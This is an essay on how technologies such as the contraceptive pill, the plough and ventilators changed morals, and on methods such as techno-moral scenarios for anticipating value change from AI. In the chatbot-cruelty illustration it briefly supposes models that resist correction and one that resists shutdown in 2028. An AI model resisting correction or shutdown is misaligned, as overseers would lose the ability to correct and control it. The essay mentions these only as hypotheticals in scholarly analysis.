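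Technology has worked both for and against concern for farm animals. Vaccines and antibiotics made factory farming possible, and industrial farms hid animals from public view, while activists used cameras to show people what happened inside. By 2015, nearly a third of Americans told pollsters that animals should have the same rights as people, yet meat production in North America and Europe has grown steadily since the 1960s. Supporters of meat grown from cells hope that a cheap and tasty substitute will make it easier for people to feel concern for animals or act on it.

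The best statistical evidence that a technology can change morals comes from the plough. Ploughing takes upper-body strength and is hard to combine with looking after children, so in societies that ploughed, men did most of the farming. Societies that relied on hoes and digging sticks divided the work more evenly. The economists Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn found that descendants of ploughing societies still have less equal views about the roles of men and women, and that fewer of their women have jobs, own firms or sit in parliament. The pattern held after they allowed for income, religion, family structure and many other factors. Societies that already favoured men might have been quicker to adopt the plough, so the economists also used the suitability of the land for ploughing to test whether the plough was the cause.

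The effect is small, and nobody knows what these societies believed before they had ploughs, so Hopster and colleagues describe the case as two groups growing apart rather than as a change from a known starting point. But unlike the story about pistols, this case has a comparison group, the societies that did not plough. The norms also outlived the farming that had produced them, because the plough encouraged a division of labour and customs such as dowry grew up around it.

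### Six mechanisms

Danaher and Sætra, who write on the ethics of technology, identify six mechanisms by which technology changes morals. The first two concern decisions, the next three relationships, and the last perception. *Conceptual Mediation in Technomoral Change* (Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink, 2025) calls this the most comprehensive list so far, though Danaher and Sætra do not claim that it is complete. The AI examples in the table are possibilities.

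| Mechanism | Past example | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| New options | Ventilators kept bodies going after the brain had stopped, so doctors had to decide when to switch them off. | A family can talk to a chatbot that imitates a dead parent, and has to decide whether that is respectful. |
| Changed costs of decisions | Reliable contraception made sex outside marriage less risky, and more people came to accept it. | A condolence letter takes seconds to produce, so people may stop taking one as a sign of care. |
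| New relationships | Telephones and the internet let people befriend someone they had never met, and raised the question of what they owed each other. | People form attachments to companion chatbots and may come to think that a chatbot can be wronged. |
| Changed burdens and expectations | Smartphones made people reachable all day, and others began to expect a quick reply. | Patients expect a doctor to have checked a diagnosis with an AI. |
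| Changed balance of power | Cheap cameras let citizens record the police, who then had more to answer for. | A patient with a chatbot can challenge a specialist, who then owes her a fuller explanation. |
| Changed perception | Ultrasound images led many parents to see a fetus as a separate being, or as a patient. | People who see doctors' error rates beside an AI's may start to regard unaided judgement as a hazard. |

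A developer who used the list as a set of prompts would probably find possibilities that a single engineer would miss, but couldn't tell from the list which of them will happen. As Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink note, Danaher and Sætra accept that one technology can have opposite moral effects in different settings. For instance, if AI-written text makes it harder to know what is true, people might value honesty more because it is scarcer, or they might give up on it and read whatever they find comforting.

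The mechanisms also overlap. Contraception changed the consequences of a decision, as well as what couples expected of each other and who controlled the timing of children. A technology can have a further effect once the first has taken hold. According to Atria's *Abortion timeline*, the pill helped stop Dutch people from seeing birth control as a stepping stone to abortion, and then, together with freer sexual morals, created the conditions for a public debate about abortion.

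### How much do new concepts matter?

Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink think the six mechanisms leave out an important step. The ventilator gave doctors a new option but did not settle what they were allowed to do. In their view, morals changed through the concept of "brain death", which made it acceptable to switch off the machine and to remove organs. They call this conceptual mediation.

Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink distinguish three versions of the claim that moral change involves concepts. The weak version says that concepts are often involved but need not be, so if smartphones lead people to expect quick replies, that is already a moral change. The moderate version says that concepts are always involved, so the change becomes moral only when people start to think of a *duty* to reply. The strong version adds that a concept must itself change or a new one must appear, as might happen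 if people began to speak of "digital ownership" in virtual worlds. Hopster and colleagues find the moderate version plausible but do not defend any of the three at length.

Their other main example is in vitro fertilisation (IVF), which led to its first birth in 1978 and later allowed infertile couples, single people and same-sex couples to have children. "Reproductive autonomy" was already a familiar idea from disputes over contraception and abortion. In the 1990s advocates applied it to IVF, and access to IVF became a question of rights. Reproductive autonomy is now a constitutional right in South Africa. The debate might have gone differently if most people had thought of IVF mainly as a medical experiment on future children.

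It is less clear how much the concepts themselves cause moral change. Nickel and colleagues describe the Harvard committee's work as drawing together inquiries that had been under way since the early 1950s, so "brain death" may partly have named a compromise that doctors were already approaching. A concept also may not settle the matter for good. *The Moral Life of Organs in an Age of Technological Innovation* (Blog of the APA, 2026) describes a newer technique that has reopened the debate about how to determine death. Doctors declare a donor dead because the heart has irreversibly stopped, then restore circulation to part of the body to keep the organs healthy. Some people find it hard to see how the loss of circulation was irreversible if a machine can bring it back.

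Conceptual mediation mostly makes shifts harder to anticipate. To foresee the ventilator's effects in 1952, an analyst would have had to guess a concept that was not established until 1968. Old concepts can also slow change. For example, Hopster, Rueda and Hillenbrink say that if people keep applying "moral agent" and "moral rights" only to humans, those concepts will hold back any change in how people treat AI.

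### What did people at the time expect?

A method that explains the past well may still be poor at prediction. One way to check is to look at what people expected before they knew the outcome.

*Birth Control* (1920), an unsigned British article, observed that birth control was already so common that it was too late to deplore it. The writer expected opinion to "sooner or later come round" to treating the prevention of venereal disease in the same practical way. Opinion did come round, and during the AIDS epidemic of the 1980s governments were telling people to use condoms. The writer got the direction right by noticing that people's behavior had already departed from official morality, but was vague about the timing, and the change took decades.

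Opponents of the pill also had some idea of how morals would change. *The Doctor Made Clear His Utter Contempt of Me*, a history of unmarried women's access to the pill in Scotland between about 1968 and 1980, reports that opponents saw supplying it to these women as a fundamental erosion of Christian values. Traditional sexual morality did lose much of its influence. In the United States, for example, the share of people who saw nothing wrong with premarital sex rose from 29 percent in the early 1970s to 55 percent in the 2010s. However, the Scottish opponents were speaking several years after the pill went on sale, when the change was already visible.

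Other expectations were less accurate. Dutch doctors hoped for fewer abortions and apparently did not foresee that people would become less willing to accept accidental pregnancies. *Pharmaceutisch Weekblad* notes that people also used words such as "racial improvement" and "birth ban" about the pill, which suggests that some had compulsory population control in mind. Dutch women instead came to use the pill to make their own choices. *Devaluatie van de pil* (1981) reported that, by the industry's figures, Dutch pill use had fallen by about 25 percent since 1977, and remarked that the end of the pill era seemed to be in sight, but the pill is still widely used.

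In 1976, before home pregnancy tests were widely available, a practitioner predicted in a letter to the *American Journal of Public Health* that "potentially dangerous" test kits would damage the reputations of manufacturers and medical laboratories unless lawmakers stepped in. Nickel and colleagues say that doctors had some reason to doubt whether women could use the first kits correctly, because the procedure was complicated. The practitioner focused on bad test results, which are a hard impact, and on the standing of the profession. The practitioner was right that doctors' authority was at stake but saw its loss as a danger, whereas many women later welcomed it.

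*Population decline* reports that Paul Ehrlich's 1968 book *The Population Bomb* encouraged many biologists to study fertility control, and that Ehrlich predicted in 1971 that by 2000 Britain would be a group of impoverished islands with 70 million hungry inhabitants. Ehrlich gave a place, a number and a date, so it is clear that he was wrong. His forecast wasn't about values, but few moral predictions from the time are specific enough to be proved wrong so clearly.

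These predictions are too few and too haphazardly chosen to give a success rate. A fair test would gather every prediction made about a technology before its release, including the dull, forgotten ones. Still, the better predictions here extended a change already under way, and the worse ones overlooked how people would adapt to the technology.

Some scholars argue, according to Hopster and colleagues, that contraception helped make homosexuality more acceptable, a consequence that would have been harder, though not impossible, to predict. One argument against homosexual relations had been that sex was legitimate only if it could produce children, and that argument lost force once married couples routinely prevented conception. An analyst in 1960 could have listed the arguments people gave for each sexual norm and marked the ones the pill would weaken. That would have shown that the norm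 against homosexuality might weaken, but not whether people would give it up or find a new argument for it.

### Hindsight and the technologies that changed nothing

The cases in this literature are famous because morals changed. Hopster and colleagues say they chose episodes in which technology seemed to play a noteworthy role, and that they picked the pill partly because others so often discuss it. Choosing cases this way is reasonable for studying how technology can change morals, but it is a serious problem for estimating how likely a new technology is to do so.

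Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 out of 1,000 technologies changed a moral norm, and that all 50 did it by adding options or making existing ones easier or harder to choose. Nearly every useful technology does one of these things. If 900 of the other 950 did so too, then 950 technologies had this feature, and only 50 of them, or 5.3 percent, changed a norm. The rate for all technologies was 5 percent, so knowing that a technology had this feature would hardly help an analyst predict a shift. A feature that was common among the 50 and rare among the rest would be much more useful, but nobody can find it without studying the rest.

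Researchers have a few cases of technologies that left morals largely unchanged. Condoms were available for centuries without overturning sexual morality. The pill had little effect on young Dutch women whose doctors and pharmacists opposed it. Nickel and colleagues mention the software that carmakers used to cheat on emissions tests, which caused widespread indignation but no moral uncertainty, because people already knew that cheating was wrong. Researchers can probably learn more from these cases than from another account of a technology famous for changing morals.

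Hindsight also makes moral change look more direct than it was, because historians who know the outcome can pick out the earlier facts that fit it. The meat case shows how much knowing the outcome helps. Hopster and colleagues explain the end of duelling and the change in sexual morality with some assurance, but they say firm predictions may be premature for meat, the one case whose outcome is still open.

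Van de Poel argues that value change has mechanisms but no general laws, which suggests that this caution will always be necessary. People act on reasons that depend on their circumstances, so the same device can lead them to do different things. He also denies that technology, or anything else, is always the main driver of change. He may be a little too pessimistic about what comparison can achieve. Marie and Zwiers found a condition under which the pill's effects disappeared, and the plough study found a pattern across many societies. Neither result is a law, but such findings could eventually help analysts judge when to expect a mechanism to work.

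### What carries over to AI

For AI advice in medicine, the Dutch case suggests asking radiologists what they privately think of a colleague who reads scans without AI, and what they believe other radiologists think. If most already want to rely on AI but hold back because they expect disapproval, the norm could change quickly once a few do so openly. If most privately prefer reading scans without it, the Dutch case gives less reason to expect a change, although pressure from courts could still cause one.

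An analyst could also look for people who would promote the technology for reasons unrelated to its moral effects. A malpractice insurer might demand an AI check on every scan to reduce its payouts, without holding any view about what makes a careful doctor, much as family doctors prescribed the pill without wanting a sexual revolution. Another option is to list the arguments behind existing norms. For example, one reason to give doctors the final say is that their judgment is the most reliable. If AI systems become more reliable, that reason weakens, and other norms that rest on it may weaken too.

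The abortion rate shows the risk of relying on a single indicator. AI could reduce the number of missed tumours while making people less forgiving of each one that is still missed. The number of lawsuits might then stay level even though people had come to expect much more of doctors. Mock jurors blamed radiologists more heavily for missing a bleed that an AI had caught, which is some evidence that people could react this way.

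These inferences show what could happen and in a few places suggest a direction, but they give no basis for estimating how large a change would be or when it would come. The cases also differ from AI in ways that could matter. The pill, the plough and the ventilator did not learn from their users' reactions, so none of them had an influence incentive. These episodes therefore offer no precedent for a device that learns to change what its users want, although history has plenty of examples of deliberate persuasion and of side effects. Dutch women also had to get the pill from a doctor, while anyone with a phone can consult a chatbot, so doctors and pharmacists who object have much less power to slow the spread of chatbots.

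AI might even suppress the uncertainty that preceded new norms in the medical cases. Nickel and colleagues suggest that social media already does something similar by dividing people into groups that no longer puzzle over moral questions together. An assistant that gave each user a confident answer in private could have the same effect. The anaesthesiologists of 1957 took their question to the pope, and the newspapers argued about his reply. If they had each asked a chatbot instead, medical practice might have changed just as much, but there would have been far less public argument for anyone to notice.

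## How are techno-moral scenarios and vignettes made, and how far can they be trusted?

The historical cases suggest questions to ask before a technology spreads. A techno-moral scenario is a reasoned story, built from the answers, about how a technology and the morality around it change each other over time. A techno-moral vignette is a short fictional scene from such a future, meant to start a discussion.

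Both methods respond to a weakness in ordinary technology assessment, which judges a future technology by present morals. *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies* (Brey, 2012) describes one approach in which assessors compare a technology's likely features with a checklist of nine issues, including privacy and sustainability. The comparison may mislead if people's views have changed by the time the technology is common. Privacy might matter less to people who grew up with personal information widely available, and people might think differently about responsibility once software helps them make decisions. The mock jurors who blamed radiologists for overruling an AI may be an early example of this change in views about responsibility.

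*Developing scenarios of moral controversies concerning new biomedical technologies*, a Dutch research plan from 4TU.Ethics and Technology, found three faults in earlier scenario studies. The studies mostly relied on technologists' judgement, so they dealt with moral questions haphazardly. They also tended to describe future societies in which nobody disagreed. Most seriously, they treated moral beliefs as if technology could not affect them.

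### The three steps

*Anticipating the Interaction between Technology and Morality* (Boenink, Swierstra and Stemerding, 2010) proposed a procedure to fix this. As Brey summarises it, the scenario writers start by describing the "moral landscape", meaning the beliefs, practices and regulations that bear on the technology. Next they work out what people are likely to argue about when the technology arrives, using published debates and workshops with policymakers and other experts. Then they argue for which outcome of each dispute is most plausible. Those outcomes form the moral landscape for another round, which considers a newer version of the technology.

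The landscape has to include rules that nobody currently discusses. Swierstra, Stemerding and Boenink call these "cold" morality, as opposed to "hot" ethics, in a chapter of Sollie and Düwell's *Evaluating New Technologies* (2009). In debates about new technology, people usually take the value of health for granted but argue about the medical use of embryonic stem cells. A technology can make a cold rule controversial, so a list of current controversies would be a poor starting point.

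For the second step, the writers use a catalogue of recurring arguments that Swierstra compiled with Arie Rip, a Dutch scholar of science and technology. The two called it NEST-ethics, after "new and emerging science and technology". Its premise is that people will argue about the next technology much as they argued about earlier ones.

| Subject | What promoters typically claim | What critics typically reply |
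|---|---|---|
| Consequences | The technology will make people healthier, richer or safer. | The promise is hype, the side effects will outweigh it, there is a better way to get the same benefit, or the benefit is not really a good thing. |
| Rights and duties | People have a right to it, at least if they harm nobody by using it. | The principle is wrong, does not apply here, supports the opposite conclusion, or matters less than another principle. |
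| Justice | The benefits will reach everybody in time. | They will reach only those who can pay, unless governments step in. |
| The good life | Humanity should always push past its limits. | We should not play God, defy nature, make life too easy to have meaning, solve social problems with gadgets, or release forces we can't control. |
| Technology and morals | Nobody can stop it, it is nothing new, and people will get used to it. | Society can steer it, and this is a slippery slope to moral decay. |

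One argument also leads to another. Promoters often call a technology revolutionary to attract money, critics reply that a revolution brings unknown dangers, and the promoters then say that the technology is only a small improvement on what everybody already uses. Scenario writers can use such chains of argument to guess how a debate will develop.

The hardest step is predicting how the dispute ends. People can adapt the technology to their morals, adapt their morals to the technology, or do some of both. Swierstra and his colleagues offer two guides. First, abstract principles that have proved useful in many settings, such as avoiding harm and respecting autonomy, change more slowly than their applications. For example, the requirement that patients give informed consent changes faster than the principle of autonomy behind it, and views on whether a ten-year-old should be asked for consent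 change faster still. Second, people tend to drop norms that are very hard to follow, so a norm will probably gain support if a technology makes it easier to follow and lose support if the technology makes it harder.

The first guide has important exceptions. As Swierstra and his colleagues admit in a footnote, the condemnation of homosexuality and the belief in a natural hierarchy between men and women were very old, yet both lost much of their force within a few decades, partly because of the contraceptive pill. An analyst in 1960 who counted them as robust would have missed two of the largest moral changes of the century.

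### The obesity pill

The chapter tests the method on an imaginary pill that lets people eat as much as they like without gaining weight. It describes the moral landscape of the Netherlands, where two views of obesity compete. One holds that obesity shows a weak will and that people have a duty to control their weight. The other, popular among policymakers and scientists, holds that people get fat because of their surroundings, so the state should make those surroundings healthier.

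When the pill arrives, its makers promise an end to obesity and its costs. Moralists object that people can now buy a lean body without earning it, and that they will lose their self-control. Because moralists believe in individual choice, they have trouble opposing a voluntary purchase, so they argue that dependence on a drug is not real autonomy. The policy camp worries that poorer people won't be able to afford the pill and that governments will lose interest in making people's surroundings healthier. The makers answer the moralists that willpower was only the best method available before medicine found a better one, and they ask the policy camp why anyone needs paternalism if a drug gets the same result.

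In the settlement the chapter describes, doctors at first give the pill only to patients with severe obesity whom nothing else has helped. But there is no sharp line between disease and bad habits, and people who face contempt for their weight have good reason to ask for a diagnosis. People can also buy the pill online, and it becomes a lifestyle drug. Fewer people regard obesity as a sin, exercise starts to look like a waste of time, and self-control over food seems a quaint form of masochism. Swierstra and his colleagues call this "the liberation of fun". The abstract principles have not changed, but people now interpret health, autonomy and justice in ways that favour the pill.

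The story is persuasive, but it is only one of several that the same steps could produce, as the chapter says. Its stated aim is to stimulate the imagination, so it counts it as an advantage that different people would imagine different outcomes. For anyone who wants a forecast this is a weakness, because the method has no rule for choosing between two plausible settlements. (Cross-impact balance, which checks whether assumed outcomes fit together, can at least remove the inconsistent ones.)

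Boenink and colleagues' own scenario, set in the Netherlands between 2010 and 2030, follows how advances in molecular medicine and nanotechnology might change the moral rules for medical experiments on human beings. The same three philosophers wrote another, *Exploring the interaction between technology and morality* (Stemerding, Swierstra and Boenink), on screening people for genetic susceptibility to common diseases. Medicine suits the method because it has explicit rules and plenty of written argument about its disputes, both of which are scarcer for what people do with a chatbot at home.

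### Vignettes and the students who wrote them

A full scenario is too long for a public meeting, so the Rathenau Institute, a Dutch body that studies technology and society, commissioned short vignettes about synthetic biology, the engineering of living things. Master's students at Maastricht and Twente wrote first drafts, which Swierstra and Boenink then developed. Rerimassie and Stemerding (2014), in *SynBio Politics*, present the vignettes as starting points for debate and state that they are not predictions. Readers consider what has changed in the world of the story, which character's argument they like most, whether they would want to live there, and who should act.

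The institute used the vignettes to prepare a debate in Amsterdam on September 30, 2011, between six members of Dutch political youth organisations and six students from iGEM, an international competition in which teams engineer microorganisms. The public needed some introduction to synthetic biology, since 83 percent of EU citizens had never heard of it, according to a 2010 survey cited by Rerimassie and Stemerding. The vignettes gave the young politicians something to disagree about before there were any products.

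Later, the students wrote the stories themselves. Betten, Rerimassie and colleagues followed seven iGEM teams from May to October 2014 (*Constructing future scenarios as a tool to foster responsible research and innovation*, 2018). Each team wrote an "application scenario", a realistic account of how its invention might reach users, as well as techno-moral vignettes set in a world where many people already used it. Two of the researchers coached the teams and afterwards interviewed 12 students.

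The students said the work helped them see their projects in a wider context and think about their role as scientists. They agreed that writing the stories was necessary for this and that a checklist would not have been enough. One explained that ethical questions came up when they had to imagine a character's life, but not in scientific texts. Some also found it easier to be honest about their inventions, which is difficult in a competition that rewards salesmanship.

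A student team from Darmstadt changed its design partly because of the scenario work. The students were engineering bacteria to make a dye for cheap solar cells, and chose Senegal as their example. They realised that the dye would have to be shipped from where it was made, so they switched to one that is easier to turn into powder. The change was sensible, but it came from thinking about shipping, not about how solar cells might affect anyone's values. Another team, which was developing a smart bandage for burns, decided to introduce it in hospitals before selling it in shops.

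The evidence is limited because the students had volunteered, there was no comparison group, and the people who coached them also judged the results. Betten and colleagues acknowledge that the coaching mattered, and they saw no increase in the students' awareness of the limits of their technical knowledge. The study gives some reason to use vignettes in training engineers, but no reason to rely on them as forecasts, because it examined how the students learned and did not test whether the futures in the stories were likely.

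### An AI example: cruelty to chatbots

On October 8, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would ban "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its AI models from November 12. Business Standard reported that month, in *Can AI 'feel' pain?*, that the ban covers only extreme cases and exempts ordinary frustration, dark fiction and research. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. TechSpot reported in December 2026, in *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake*, that he has also called protecting the models' welfare "very dangerous". He thinks that models told in training that their welfare matters will become very hard to control.

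The rest of this example is an illustration. Its arguments, events and dates are invented, and it is not a forecast.

**The moral landscape.** Most people see a chatbot as a tool and think insulting it is at worst silly. Others think cruelty to a chatbot is bad for the person who is cruel, whatever the chatbot feels. A small group thinks the chatbot itself might be wronged. Behind these views are two cold rules, that cruelty is wrong and that what people type in private is their own business. A ban on abuse heats up both rules by bringing them into conflict.

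**The controversy.** Supporters of a ban promise that it will prevent possible suffering with almost no downside. Critics reply that there is nobody there to suffer, that talk of welfare will make models resist correction, and that a company could cut off abusive conversations without teaching its models about their own interests. Customers claim a right to say what they like, since they harm nobody. Supporters agree that people may say what harms nobody, but answer that nobody can rule out harm here. Critics ask why software should get protection that chickens do not. Supporters cite animal cruelty laws as a precedent, and critics warn that protecting models from insults will eventually lead to a right not to be switched off.

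**The settlement.** The principle of avoiding harm is robust, but it can't decide this dispute while people disagree about whether there is any harm. They more easily agree that sustained cruelty is an ugly habit, especially in front of children. By 2029 most companies ban it as misconduct and leave welfare out of their models' training, which meets Suleyman's objection. Companies can easily enforce the ban on their own servers but cannot enforce it on models that people run at home, so the norm is strong in offices and schools and weak elsewhere. So far, an existing norm of decency covers more situations, but most people have not changed their minds about whose interests matter.

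**The next round.** In 2033 many families have an assistant that has known their children for years. A company retires the model behind its assistant and deletes the assistant's memories, and some customers call this cruel. The 2029 norm against shouting at assistants doesn't cover this case. But a generation of children has learned from that norm to feel ashamed of shouting at an assistant, and many of them find it natural to think that the deleted assistant had something to lose. The norm was popular because it avoided the question of whether assistants have moral status, and it has now made it easier to believe that they do.

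The story could also go the other way. If a model that had learned to value its own welfare resisted a shutdown in 2028, the public might turn against all such talk and come to see politeness to a chatbot as naive. Both versions have the same starting point and arguments, so the method shows that a shift is possible but not which direction it would take. The method is still useful to developers now because it shows that a rule about users' manners could later change views about moral status.

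In a vignette from the first version, a nine-year-old might bring home a note from school because she shouted at the AI reading assistant until it stopped answering. Her father says the note is absurd because the assistant has no feelings. He has lowered his voice so that the assistant in the kitchen won't hear, and her mother asks why he did that if he believes what he just said.

### Treating an "if" as a "then"

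The best-known critic of this kind of work is Alfred Nordmann, a German philosopher of science. *Assessing Expectations* (Lucivero, Swierstra and Boenink, 2011) explains his objection with the example of brain–computer interfaces. An ethicist supposes that these might become widespread, discusses how they would affect human nature, and ends up writing as if this will happen, without considering whether anyone can build them. Nordmann argues that this feeds unjustified hopes and fears, draws attention away from present problems, and supports developers by repeating their promises. He and Rip, who had helped compile the catalogue of arguments, called for "reality checks" before any ethical evaluation.

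Lucivero and colleagues agree that ethicists should not take promises on trust, but they think checking only technical feasibility is too narrow. A developer who promises a chip for testing sperm quality at home is claiming that it will work, that men will use it as intended, and that it will meet a real need. Claims that a device will work are often too speculative, while claims that it is desirable tend not to be speculative enough, because they assume that people will go on wanting what they want today. Ethicists therefore need to question whether the device will work and imagine how people's values might change. Lucivero and colleagues also mention a reply by Armin Grunwald, who accused Nordmann and Rip of confusing applied ethics with exploratory philosophy, although he too wanted better ways to tell plausible futures from speculation.

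The original objection has less force against the chatbot example than against brain implants, because hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots. How people will react is still uncertain, and that uncertainty grows with each round. If each settlement had a 60 percent chance of being right, given that the earlier ones were, a scenario with three rounds would have about a 22 percent chance (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). A vivid story hides this, because the third round reads as smoothly as the first. *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation* (Nordmann), a later paper that criticises techno-moral scenarios by name, calls this problem "plausibility squared", meaning that one has to judge what is plausible in a world that is itself only more or less plausible.

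Nordmann also raises a deeper objection in the later paper. By the time a technology is common, people will have fitted it into their values and will judge it differently from us. He thinks we cannot imagine ourselves as those people, and that it is paternalistic to judge their technologies by our standards. He would rather have us imagine alternative worlds, without presenting them as possible futures, and ask whether they would be good for people like us. He adds that focusing too much on the future can make us overlook what already exists. Policymakers who expected new research to determine the future energy mix were surprised by fracking, which was an old idea.

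The obesity pill chapter had already tried to answer the charge of paternalism. It rejects both the view that present morals are always right and the view that later ones must be better. People today know less about the pill than its future users will, but they still have alternatives and have not yet built their lives around it. The chapter compares them to the people in John Rawls's "original position", who choose principles of justice without knowing what place they will have in society. This is a fair defence of judging the future, but it gives no reason to think the imagined future will resemble the real one. Nordmann's own proposal avoids that problem because it doesn't present its imagined world as a possible future. For the same reason, it can't help a company work out what a product might lead to before deciding whether to release it.

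Brey objects instead that the method predicts what people will argue about, when an ethicist should ask what they ought to argue about. Some important problems never cause a controversy because the technology is too complex or opaque for the public to notice them, while some controversies rest on misunderstandings. This may be the method's most serious limitation for AI. If an assistant gradually changes what its users want and they are happy with the result, nobody will object, and a scenario that moves from one public dispute to the next will omit the change. The method is therefore better suited to open conflicts over norms than to value drift.

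### Lay writers and language models

Philosophers and their students wrote most of the scenarios described so far, and there are limits to what they can imagine. For *My Future with My Chatbot* (2024), Kimon Kieslich, Natali Helberger and Nicholas Diakopoulos asked 106 people in the United States to write short stories about how personal chatbots might affect individuals and society. The writers also explained why these effects mattered to them and which of their values were involved. The stories covered both welcome and unwelcome effects, which varied with the writers' backgrounds and attitudes to AI. A small group of experts would probably have missed some of this variety. But the writers related the effects to values they already held, so the stories have the same problem that techno-moral scenarios were meant to solve.

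In *Simulating Policy Impact*, also from 2024, Julia Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos had GPT-4 write pairs of stories about harms from generative AI in the media, one without the transparency rules in the European Union's AI Act and one with them. Then 234 people rated the stories for severity, plausibility and other qualities. The raters thought the rules would reduce harms to work and well-being but do little for social cohesion or security.

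Today's models are much more capable than GPT-4, and they can write hundreds of scenarios in the time a workshop takes to write one. They should be good at the second step, because their training data includes a vast number of old arguments about technology. It is less clear that they would choose a settlement well, and a hundred stories from one model may all overlook the same possibilities. The model's maker also has an interest in how the question of cruelty to chatbots is answered. The ratings measured readers' impressions of the stories, and readers can find an unlikely story plausible.

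### Has anyone checked a scenario against events?

No published study seems to have scored a techno-moral scenario against what later happened. This is partly because the method's developers stopped presenting scenarios as predictions. The 4TU.Ethics and Technology research plan had included the hypothesis that the method could "plausibly predict future moral controversies", and a plan to pair each speculative scenario with a historical case. The obesity pill chapter says instead that producing truth about the future is impossible.

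The imaginary obesity pill can now be roughly compared with real drugs. American regulators approved semaglutide for weight loss in 2021, and online sellers have helped such drugs spread well beyond the most serious cases, as the chapter predicted. But semaglutide reduces appetite, whereas the imaginary pill let people eat all they wanted, so the chapter's main moral prediction hasn't been properly tested. To find out whether people now see obesity less as a moral failing, researchers would need comparable surveys from before and after the drugs became popular.

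A fair test would score predictions of the arguments separately from predictions of the settlement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team predicts 20 arguments, and the real debate contains 15, of which 12 were on the team's list. The team found 80 percent of the real arguments, and 60 percent of its list was right. It would still have to beat the score from merely copying out the catalogue for each new technology, which might be nearly as high because the catalogue is so general.

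Scoring the settlement would require the writers to make specific predictions in advance. For the chatbot example, they might say that by the end of 2029 at least three of the five largest chatbot companies will ban abuse of their models, and that most adults in a named survey will call such abuse wrong even if the chatbot feels nothing. They would also have to give each alternative ending a probability, since a team that publishes three endings without probabilities can claim success whichever one happens. People who did not help write the scenarios should then score a whole set of them, not just the memorable ones. Boenink and colleagues' scenario about medical experiments would be a good place to start, because most of the period it covers, 2010 to 2030, has already passed.

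## How can the range of possible future values be narrowed?

A techno-moral scenario follows one or a few paths, and its readers cannot tell how many others the writers failed to imagine. Another approach starts with the whole range of values a society might come to hold and rules out as much of it as possible. The range is vast, since there are 3,628,800 ways to rank Schwartz's ten basic values even if nobody adds, drops or redefines one.

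### Danaher's axiological futurism

Danaher, who also helped compile the list of six mechanisms, uses the term "axiological futurism" for the systematic study of how a civilisation's axiology, or theory of what is good and bad, might change (*Axiological Futurism*, 2021). He wants to map where values could go, rather than make precise forecasts, so that people can plan for more than one outcome.

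*Predicting what future people value*, an online introduction to the subject, responds to people who think even this is a waste of time because our descendants' values will either resemble ours or differ in ways nobody can predict. It replies that values have changed a great deal throughout history and that researchers have already made progress in predicting them. The point about history is convincing, but the progress is harder to judge. When a reader asked for examples, the author cited work on how evolutionary pressures might select against compassionate values, for instance in a race to colonise space, but did not claim that anyone had yet made a successful prediction.

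On Danaher's account, an axiology covers what is good and bad, and whose good counts. It also covers how these goods and beings rank, and what attitude people should take to a value, such as promoting it as much as possible or simply protecting it. He leaves out rules of conduct because he thinks they depend on beliefs about what is good. For example, someone who does not believe that animals can be harmed will see no direct duty towards them. But norms can also change before beliefs about what is good do, as in the hospital where radiologists consult an AI only because colleagues seem to expect it, and a map of axiologies would not show that change.

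Danaher recognises three kinds of change: in whose interests count, which values people hold, and how they rank those values. He leaves out reinterpretation, although he notes elsewhere that people can stay committed to justice while changing their minds about what it requires.

Danaher divides the causes of change into intellectual and material drivers. Intellectual drivers include arguments that expose a contradiction in people's values, but also less rational influences, such as an attractive person's example. Material drivers are changes in the conditions of life. He thinks it is probably not a coincidence that countries abolished slavery after the industrial revolution began, when machines had reduced the demand for forced labour. He expects the two kinds of driver to influence each other, since ideas lead to new technologies, which prompt new ideas.

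### Exploring the map

Danaher's first group of methods maps the logical variations of a value. Theories of equality, for example, differ over whether opportunities should be equal and whether outcomes should be, which gives four combinations. An analyst could do the same for the value of deciding for oneself. Conceptions of this value could differ over whether a person has to do the reasoning or only make the final choice, and whether advice from an AI compromises her independence more than advice from a friend. A patient who follows a chatbot's recommendation decides for herself under only some of the four resulting conceptions. People can picture two or three such dimensions at once, but ten would give 1,024 combinations, so Danaher suggests using computers for larger maps.

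Listing a combination of values is easier than understanding what it would be like to live by it. People have trouble imagining a world where a morality they reject is correct, which philosophers and psychologists call imaginative resistance. Danaher replies that historians and anthropologists routinely describe moral outlooks they do not share, much as a historian of science can explain phlogiston without believing in it. This is a good answer for describing a future morality, but a weaker one for judging it fairly. Historians can also check their accounts against letters and sermons by people who held the old view, and no such sources exist for future moralities.

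Researchers can also look for the causes of value change, using history, cross-cultural comparisons, psychological experiments and computer models of how norms spread. One objection comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that human history is a single, unique event. Researchers cannot, for example, rerun it without the contraceptive pill to see what happens to sexual morality. Danaher accepts this objection and calls his project informed speculation rather than strict science.

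Danaher may concede too much, because researchers can compare parts of history, as in the plough study, even though history as a whole happens only once. He suggests studying places where a technology arrived early, such as Japan, where people generally accept robots more readily than Westerners do. Such comparisons can support a claim about a mechanism, but not a forecast for a whole civilisation. They will probably be harder to make for chatbots, because a few companies' products reached much of the world at almost the same time, leaving few societies without them to serve as a comparison.

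Danaher's remaining methods help groups think together. A lone author tends to follow one technology to one conclusion, while an unstructured group often defers to its loudest member. He recommends that members first produce ideas individually, then criticise and extend each other's before agreeing on a joint result. He and his colleagues used this procedure to draw up a research agenda on government by algorithm.

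### Three kinds of intelligence

Danaher shows what a map might look like by adapting a theory by the historian Ian Morris, who argues that the way a society captures energy shapes its values. Foragers, who could not store much and had to share, were fairly equal. Farming societies relied on heavy manual labour and came to justify hierarchy. Societies that burn fossil fuels are more politically equal and less tolerant of violence. Danaher replaces energy with intelligence, meaning the ability to solve problems, and draws a triangle with an idealised society at each corner.

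In one corner of the triangle, people rely on individual intelligence and value self-determination and personal responsibility. In another, they rely on the intelligence of groups and value solidarity and common ownership. In the last, they rely on machines for the important thinking, human intelligence loses status, and people value leisure, play and abundance. Real societies lie inside the triangle. Danaher thinks that until recently they moved mostly between the individual and the group, and that AI has added a third direction.

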